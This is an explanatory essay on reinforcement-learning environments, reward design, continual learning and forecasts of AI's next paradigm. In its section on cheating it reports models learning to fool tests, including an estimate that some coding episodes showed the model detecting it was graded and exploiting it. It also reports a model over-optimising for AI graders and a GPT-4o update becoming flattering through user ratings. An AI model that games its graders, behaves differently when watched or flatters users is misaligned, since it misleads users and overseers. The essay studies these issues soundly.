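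In *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许 reports SemiAnalysis estimates that by July 2026 a good software task cost over $10,000 and the big laboratories' data budgets for the year were on course to exceed $10 billion. At that price, $10 billion spent entirely on such tasks would buy fewer than a million of them.

Models can help build the tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that choose a feature of an existing program, specify what it does and build a task around it, without an old bug report or fix. To make longer tasks, the agents add requirements, make parts of the program depend on one another, and write tests for the combined result. *SWE-World* saves money in another way, by training one model to predict what the virtual computer would return after each command and another to predict whether the tests would pass. This allows training without running the program, but the reward is only as reliable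 as the predictions.

*An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, draws on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies. The interviewees found it hard to add tasks without lowering their quality, largely because managing and checking so many task builders takes a lot of work.

Long tasks also provide very little feedback for their length. An attempt with an even chance of success yields one bit of information, even if it runs to 500,000 tokens. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy compares this to "sucking supervision through a straw". The single reward also applies to the whole attempt, so a success reinforces even the mistakes the model later corrected.

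Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, get more feedback by going back to an earlier point in the attempt. Say a model failed to fix the calendar bug after deciding, at step 40, to rewrite all the code that handles dates. Their software restores the virtual computer to its state at step 40, has the model choose a different action, such as editing a single function, and lets it continue to the end. The score for the original decision is

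A = r(original attempt) − r(alternative attempt)

If the alternative succeeds, the decision to rewrite everything scores 0 − 1 = −1. If both fail, it scores 0. The alternative may succeed by luck, and every replay takes more computation. The method also requires restoring an earlier state exactly, which is possible with a virtual computer but not with a customer or a chemical reaction.

Models also learn to cheat, because a model that earns a reward by fooling the tests becomes more likely to fool them again. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to this as a mark of a good environment. The *MiMo-V2.6* team audits the model's attempts and tries to break its own scoring, before and during training. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's report on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high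 risk of cheating contained hidden signs that the model had detected that it was being graded, and about 6% were actively exploitative.

### Work that no program can check

Even in software, passing the tests isn't the only goal. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, points out that a reward has to turn correctness, efficiency, security and readability into a number. Outside software and mathematics, there may be nothing like a test suite. In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy gave two reasons for models' strength in technical fields. The first is that unit tests give a clear yes or no, while writing is much harder to judge. The second is that businesses pay more for technical work, so developers concentrate on it.

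The usual substitute for a verifier is a rubric, a list of specific criteria that another model uses to mark the work. The MiMo team builds copies of office settings from real files and imitation software, then has agents explore them and write tasks with rubrics. In the GLM-5 team's environment for making slides, a program renders each slide and checks its layout. These methods can check whether a report contains the right total or whether the text fits on a slide, but they can't as easily check whether the report gives good advice.

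When a task is hard, a judge that makes few errors can still reward mostly bad work. Suppose only 1% of a model's attempts are good, and the judge accepts all of these and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will reward 100 good ones and 495 bad ones, so 83% of the rewards go to bad work. Training would then mostly teach the model to produce whatever misleads the judge. This may already be happening. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much AI graders shaped its training.

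Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public exchange for environments, discusses alternatives in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026). One is to base rubrics on information found by searching, and another is to learn from changes that programmers made to their code. Both tie the reward to something other than the judge's opinion.

### From environments to experience

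Karpathy gives his own sequence of data sources in an August 2025 post, reproduced by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*. Pretraining needed text from the internet. Supervised fine-tuning needed conversations, with answers written by contract workers. Reinforcement learning needs environments where a model can act, see what happens and potentially do much better than it could by imitating an expert. Each source adds to the earlier ones, and the main problem each time is collecting a large, varied and high-quality set.

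Environments have existed for years. Karpathy recalls that OpenAI's first project, Gym, was a collection of simple ones, such as Atari games and balancing a pole on a cart. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview he calls the field's early turn to game-playing agents a misstep. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026) explains what went wrong when such an agent tried to use a computer. It started from scratch, so it didn't know what a button was or that clicking "Search" would find flights. Pretrained models already know this. As with reasoning models, the feedback was available for years before a model could learn from it.

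Karpathy is optimistic about environments but pessimistic about reinforcement learning. In the August post, he says he distrusts reward functions and doubts that people use anything like reinforcement learning to solve intellectual problems. He expects a better way of learning, but thinks nobody has properly invented it yet. This reverses Morris's advice, because Karpathy thinks the field has the right kind of data and still needs a new idea for how to learn from it.

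David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, have more faith in the method. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), published in the same month as Morris's essay, starts from a similar premise, that the supply of human data good enough to improve a strong model is running out and "a new source of data is required". They argue that this source should be the agent's own experience, because the data has to improve as the agent does, and a fixed dataset can't. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. In 2024 it performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

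Silver and Sutton want to extend this from proofs to the real world. Agents would act and observe continuously for months or years, instead of starting afresh with each request, and their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions. For example, a cake recipe would be rewarded if people who ate the cake said it was good, rather than if an expert read the recipe and approved it. A model trained on experts' advance judgements can't discover recipes that experts underrate. For a broad goal such as getting fitter, a second network would select and combine measurements such as resting heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward, and adjust the combination if the user was dissatisfied.

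This would supply rewards for much of the work that no program can check, but it makes the problem of long tasks worse. If an assistant's fitness advice takes three months to show results, each attempt gives only one noisy outcome after that wait. The same person can't try 15 other kinds of advice from the same starting point, so the group comparison that R1's training relied on isn't possible. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from physical experience can go only as fast as events in the world, and suggest that this may slow AI's self-improvement.

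### Learning from users and from laboratories

In September 2025 Cursor, which makes programming software, said it was retraining its autocomplete model several times a day based on whether users accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them 28% more often. This is continual learning, in which a model keeps improving after release, but only at one short task where users respond immediately.

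Users' reactions are a risky reward for less clear-cut tasks. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A rating given straight after reading an answer is closer to a guess about whether the advice will work than to a report that it did.

A model can also learn from experience without changing its parameters. Karpathy suggests having it write lessons into its own instructions and occasionally training those lessons into the parameters in a separate stage, "a bit like sleep". The general models that controlled a simulated humanoid similarly carried notes and code from their practice episodes into the test. If this proved the best way to learn from deployment, the advance would be in the method, since any company with a popular product already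 has access to users' reactions.

Laboratory experiments would supply data that neither the web nor a compiler contains. Silver and Sutton expect agents to design and run their own experiments in fields such as materials science, and they mention that an agent could control a robotic arm in a laboratory. But a laboratory that ran 100 experiments a day would take about 2,700 years to match the 100 million proofs that AlphaProof generated. A measurement does give more information than a pass or fail, and a model could practise in simulation first. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward based on a simulator for an agent looking for a stronger material. However, a simulator calculates strength from equations that people already know, so only the physical experiments would add new facts.

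### Recordings of people using computers

Recordings of office work fall between Morris's candidates and this one. They are videos of a screen, but they also demonstrate the kind of work that environments are meant to teach. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy*, developers first train a model to imitate these recordings and then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a task and a screenshot, which an encoder turns into tokens, and returns text such as "click(x=3, y=2)", which software carries out.

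These recordings avoid the biggest problems of egocentric video. Software can log every click and keystroke exactly, so no one has to estimate how a hand moved. The model uses the same pointer and keyboard commands as the person, so the actions don't have to be converted for a different body. Levine's worry that video records the world rather than people's thinking also applies less, because each logged action is a decision.

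Most screen recordings online, such as software tutorials, don't include a log of the user's actions. In 2022 OpenAI worked around this for the game Minecraft by using about 2,000 hours of recordings with keystrokes to train a model that could infer the keystrokes in 70,000 hours of ordinary online video. It then trained a second model to play the game using the labelled video. A similar approach to office software would make part of YouTube useful as training data, as Morris hoped, though the useful videos would show people working on computers rather than the "rich information about physics" his essay had in mind.

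Models have become good at using computers. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of ordinary computer tasks, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*. Anthropic has not published how much of this ability came from recordings and how much from practice.

### What has improved since April 2025

When Morris wrote his essay, some people thought progress was slowing. The Freethink reprint mentions two very large new models, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, that were only marginally better than their predecessors. It also mentions a test in which language models scored just 5% on the latest mathematics olympiad. In an aside, Morris says that anyone who thought they could leave an agent running for an hour without intervention was fooling themselves.

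Three months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Fable 5.2 had directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working operating system, starting from an empty folder.

The same month, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge claimed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They worked on it for six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart to the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics.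 Stepanov's method uses a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and did much of the rest. Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two independent groups announced full confidence in it the day after its release, as Hindustan Times reports in *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Lean can't check whether the statement at the top of the file really is the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to check that, just as someone has to check that the tests for a calendar bug match the bug report. But Lean largely avoids the problem of a single reward at the end of a long task. The release has about 175,000 files, and Lean can check each intermediate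 result separately, so it can reject a wrong step long before the proof is finished.

This is strong evidence that a verifier helps a model while it works, but weaker evidence about training. The announcement did not say which version of Claude Alpöge used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, and Anthropic has not published how it trained the model to do mathematics. Alpöge's choice of approach and six weeks of computation also contributed to the proof. The proof does show that models trained mainly on text and checkable tasks were not yet near their limit in mathematics in April 2025.

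Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so the Remote Labor Index is a better test of breadth. The index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. People then judge whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. No test suite can grade most of these projects, so either the skills models learned from checkable tasks carry over to other work, or developers have found usable rewards for that work, or both. Better vision probably also helped, because many of the projects involve drawings, 3D models or video.

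The models still fail on more than half of the projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Developers disclose little about how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, but what they do say suggests that it has become a larger part of training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that developers mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023 and turned to reinforcement learning in 2024 (quoted in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*). Karpathy's review of 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), names reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the year's major new stage of training. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement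 Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that it made up more than half of the training work at the data company Scale AI by February 2026, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. According to DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, the computation used after pretraining was more than 10% of the amount used for pretraining.

These figures measure effort rather than results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes the training data only in general terms, as a mixture of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. No developer has published a comparison of a frontier model trained with and without its environments. Pretraining has also improved, and models now use far more computation on each task.

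Scale AI's head of environments, Chetan Rane, told Kantrowitz that reinforcement learning generalises to some extent but has "fundamental limitations". Rane already sees bigger differences between models than a year earlier, and Kantrowitz expects them to grow, with one company's model good at accounting and another's at booking concert tickets. That would make environments more like ImageNet than like web text. But Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier models did, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. We can't credit the improvement to environments without knowing what else Anthropic changed, but it is larger than any reported from adding video of people's hands, and it happened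 in a general-purpose model.

### A new source or an extension of verifiers

Whether these gains support Morris's view depends on what an environment is. If a data source is anything outside the model that determines which outputs are correct, "environments" covers several data sources.

| Kind of task | What determines the reward | Was the source new in April 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Software and mathematics | Tests or a proof checker | No, these are verifiers |
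| Office work with a rubric | A model applying written criteria | Mostly not, it stands in for human judgement |
| Imitating computer recordings | What the person did | Arguably, at scale |
| Work for real users | What happens to the user afterwards | Yes, apart from ratings and clicks |
| Laboratory research | A physical measurement | Yes |

The calendar task is plainly an extension of verifiers, the fourth source on Morris's list. Karpathy's usage supports this, since his review of 2025 counts mathematics and coding puzzles as environments. In the usual method, tests determine what the model learns from an environment. The environment also returns error messages, files and web pages, which could be a reason to consider it a new source, but the model only reads these to choose its next step and isn't trained to predict them.

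If environments nonetheless count as a new data source, Morris's general thesis still holds, but video and robots look less likely to be the next source, because the one that followed R1 was software that people built to train models. Most of what developers have disclosed fits the view that environments extend verifiers. If that view is right, the paradigm that began with o1 has not run out, and Morris was wrong to expect so little from reinforcement learning. Morris could still say that going from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is not a paradigm shift, because the training method stayed the same. But then models can improve enormously without a paradigm shift, and finding the next data source is less urgent than Morris suggests.

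The proposals that best fit Morris's thesis, learning from users' long-term results and from laboratory measurements, are the ones developers have tried least. Both would clearly be new sources of facts that are not on the web. The model could also choose what to try, which it can't do with a stock of video, so it could run experiments whose results it can't yet predict.

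## Forecasting the date and kind of the next paradigm

Forecasters can estimate when the next paradigm will arrive without knowing what it will be. Scott Alexander does this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He is answering people who argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, must be far away because language models cannot lead to it. Even if they are right about language models, their conclusion follows only if the next paradigm is also far away.

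Alexander bases his estimate on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. The transformer and the language models built on it are nine years old, so he expects to wait about nine more years for something equally revolutionary, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. He dates modern deep learning from 2010, which gives a wait of sixteen years for a shift of that size, with a 25% chance that it arrives within five.

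### Where the numbers come from

The post doesn't give a formula, but the numbers follow from one assumption, that we are looking at a random moment in the paradigm's life. Let a be the paradigm's age and T the time until the next one. The share of its life that has already passed is a/(a + T), and on this assumption the share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than t whenever that share is below a/(a + t), so

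P(T > t) = a/(a + t)

Setting the formula to 1/2 gives t = a, so the median wait equals the paradigm's age. A 25% chance that the next paradigm has arrived means a 75% chance that it hasn't, and setting the formula to 3/4 gives t = a/3. For language models, the median wait is nine years, and the chance of arrival reaches 25% after three years. For deep learning, the figures are sixteen years and a little over five.

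The formula also gives a 10% chance that nothing as big as the language model arrives for another 81 years, and the average wait is infinite. Alexander's case doesn't depend on the average, because a 25% chance within three to five years is enough to show that needing a new paradigm doesn't guarantee a long wait.

### How the choice of breakthroughs changes the answer

Reasoning models are about two years old. If they count as the current paradigm, the rule gives a 25% chance of a new one within eight months and a 50% chance within two years.

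| Breakthrough to be matched | Age in 2026, in years | 25% chance within | Even chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 6 | 2 years | 6 years | 45% |
| RLHF and chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years | 56% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |

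Bigger shifts should be rarer, so some of this variation is reasonable. But people judge the size of a breakthrough in hindsight, and they forget the smaller ones. Alexander's list has three entries since 2017 but none between 1967 and 2010, although convolutional networks and policy gradients both date from that period. In thirty years RLHF may look too small to list, and anyone using the rule then would estimate a longer wait.

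The assumption that the forecast is made at a random moment also fails just after a breakthrough. The day after OpenAI announced o1, the rule would have given an even chance of another paradigm within a day.

Assuming a constant rate avoids this problem. Morris's four breakthroughs span 2012 to 2024, an average of four years apart. If new ones arrive at random at that rate, the chance of one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/4), which is 22% for one year and 71% for five. The 71% matches the table's figure for reasoning models by coincidence, and it depends just as much on which events Morris chose.

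Alexander thinks a constant rate is plausible because fields tend to gain researchers about as fast as their remaining problems get harder. He expects AI to progress faster than this, since the number of researchers has grown so quickly and AI has begun to help them. But the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and that each unit of progress has cost more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). If so, a steady rate would require ever more spending.

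There may also be a delay between discovering a paradigm and using it at scale. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander attributes most of that time to building up computing power, which developers now have. This is a good argument for a new algorithm, which could run on existing chips, but a weaker one for a new data source, because developers would still have to collect the data, such as a million hours of recordings from people's hands or a thousand days of laboratory measurements.

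### A new data source

Morris expects the next leap to come from a new data source, and the best reason to agree is that the old one is limited. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) describe an experiment in which they attributed larger gains to newer text collections than to newer model recipes. They worry that this main driver of pretraining progress will stall if text written by models turns out to be a poor supplement, because developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so much by choosing better pages from it. They did not test model-written text, and they say they have no active reason to expect it to fail.

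Pretraining has not stalled so far. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. In a paper for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

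Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, with a smaller contribution from automated research. He doesn't mention a new data source. His account fits poorly with Morris's thesis but doesn't refute it, because "long-term research" could include work on data. The test also consists entirely of code, so its results may not apply well to other kinds of text. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

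### A new learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, expects the next paradigm to be a different learning algorithm. His best evidence is the human brain. People invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design, and they can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine in a few hours. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple and much more powerful way of learning that nobody has found. He does not think either multimodal data or more reinforcement learning against verifiers will get language models to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at essentially everything. If he is right, neither Morris's candidates nor environments will be enough.

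Byrnes gives a more specific argument in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). Someone who spends a year on an unfamiliar subject ends the year thinking differently. A model with fixed parameters could imitate that person only by reproducing the whole learning process in its temporary computations, and Byrnes thinks this is far beyond what such a model can represent, however much text it can read at once. Developers could write software that collects new data and keeps retraining the model, but Byrnes says the ability to learn would then come from the software and not from imitation.

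Readers discussed this argument in the comments on Alexander's post at Astral Codex Ten. One objected that developers no longer train models only by imitation, and suspected that the obstacle to continual learning is mostly commercial, because a company whose copy of a model had learned on the job would have to start again whenever the developer released a better one. Another replied that reinforcement learning can't turn an imitator into a continual learner. The argument about imitation seems sound for a fixed model, but it doesn't rule out adding continual learning to a language model. Byrnes believes that is impossible, but he doesn't argue for it there.

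Byrnes also expects the shift to be abrupt. He guesses that getting from the new algorithm's first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of further research. Another researcher replied that a weaker version would come first and that developers would combine it with language models, so progress would look more continuous. Go programs, for example, took years to improve from good amateur to champion level. Byrnes answers that the early versions would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed by them. If he is right, present trends contain almost no warning of the shift.

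Ilya Sutskever's "age of research" is a milder version of the same position. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he expects the important advances to come from research. However, the missing ability may not need a new paradigm. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in August 2025 that continual learning was probably not as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In late November 2026, Patel still considered the speed at which people master an unfamiliar video game a key difference between people and AI. Douglas's forecast therefore looks likely to fail, though that depends on what counts as satisfying.

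### No new paradigm while scaling still pays

Alexander expects developers to stay with language models as long as more computation keeps improving them. He says new paradigms have been useful because they let scaling continue after an older method stopped turning computation into results efficiently. If language models reached that point, he expects a few months of confusion while developers tried proposals they already had, and then progress would continue from where it left off.

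OpenAI's figures partly support this. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI introduced reasoning models during that period, much as Alexander's account would predict. But pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so a forecaster who took the long flat stretch as proof that pretraining was finished would have been wrong.

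Amodei holds a similar view. In February 2026, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he has had the same hypothesis about scaling since 2017. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* lists its main ingredients as computation, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that scales. On this view, adding video or robot recordings would just make the data broader, which could matter a great deal without being a paradigm shift.

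Alexander's position is weakest in assuming that a working replacement will be available when developers need one. His own list has a 43-year gap before deep learning. Slow computers explain much of that gap, and today's developers have far more money and staff, but none of this guarantees that one of their existing proposals will work. If a replacement needed new data, collecting that data would also take time.

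### Forecasts from late 2026

The best-known recent forecasts are about how capable AI will become, not about paradigms, but they still depend on assumptions about where new abilities come from.

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel expected AGI "in the next decade or two". He argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) that if developers were close to an AI that learns as people do, they wouldn't need to train models on thousands of separate tasks with checkable results, an approach he called "doomed" in that case. Eleven months later he had changed his mind, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

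Mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel writes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In autumn 2026, one solved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each) in 88 hours. He thinks models will improve at AI research in the same way, because it also rewards persistence and combining existing ideas, and because developers can measure whether a new training recipe works. He cites Douglas's view that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

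Patel's forecast could hold even if the current paradigm ends, since automated researchers might find the next one, but it assumes they can do so mostly by running experiments on computers. That assumption fits a new algorithm or a better way of filtering text. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that past improvements in pretraining data came mainly from filtering and synthetic data, which researchers can work on without expertise in any other field. If the next paradigm required years of recordings from robots or laboratories, automating AI research would speed up its arrival much less.

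The two guests in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode recorded that November, disagree on the same question. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil says they differ mainly over whether AI could improve itself through many orders of magnitude with fixed computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Kokotajlo expects limitations such as the inefficient use of data to disappear quickly once AI does the research, so his forecast leaves little need for a new data source. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be that confident.

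Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. In an earlier podcast he had put AI's transformation of the economy 30 to 35 or more years away (*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*), so his timelines seem to have shortened too, although the two milestones differ. He also expects AI to be able to control robots well enough by 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed, so he evidently doesn't expect full automation to arrive at the same time as capable robots.

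Kokotajlo's group has shifted its forecasts further. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November all the group's forecasters said an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The largest influence on these forecasts was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. If research towards a new paradigm also doubled in speed, Alexander's median of nine years would fall to four and a half. But METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, and finding a new paradigm may not be one. Naam's September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

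### What investment shows

Investors have mostly backed language models. Quartz reported in early 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were putting tens of billions of dollars into scaling them up. It described world models as "a side bet", despite new companies led by Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li. Only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars needed to develop a leading general model, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). The industry that sells training data and environments to developers was worth about $10 billion by November 2026, according to *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026). Sutskever's company, which is betting on research, has raised $3 billion.

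These amounts don't measure how likely each approach is to become the next paradigm. Suppose an investor thinks a world-model company has a 5% chance of being worth $1 trillion and is otherwise worthless. The expected value is $50 billion, so investing a few billion makes sense even though the investor is 95% sure it will fail. A robotics company can also make money from robots that pack boxes, even if its work has no effect on frontier models. And approaches differ in cost. Language models absorb so much money partly because they need so many chips, whereas a new algorithm might need only a few researchers until it works.

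Past bets were also poor guides to the next paradigm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recalls in *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* (Burry, Clark and colleagues, 2026) that the major laboratories of 2017 were betting on agents that learned from scratch, often by playing games. The transformer appeared that same year, as a better way to translate. Spending on environments probably indicates what developers will train on next year, but it is a much weaker guide to what will come after that.

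### Why the forecasts are hard to check

If a model released in 2028 is far better than anything before it, it will probably have trained on text, video, screen recordings and thousands of new environments, with a revised architecture and more computing power. Supporters of each position could credit the ingredient they had bet on. Only the developer could test these claims by retraining the model without one of the ingredients, and it would have little reason to pay for another frontier training run.

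Outsiders usually learn about training late, if at all. They did not learn until November 2026 how little OpenAI's pretraining loss had changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) calls even that disclosure rare for a closed laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that companies are hard to compare because they train on different mixtures of data and test on different text. The METR report that changed so many forecasts is also limited. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

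The next paradigm may already have begun. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen seven times as fast since early 2026. The cause could be a new architecture, a new source of data, better synthetic text or more chips, and the published figures would look the same in each case.
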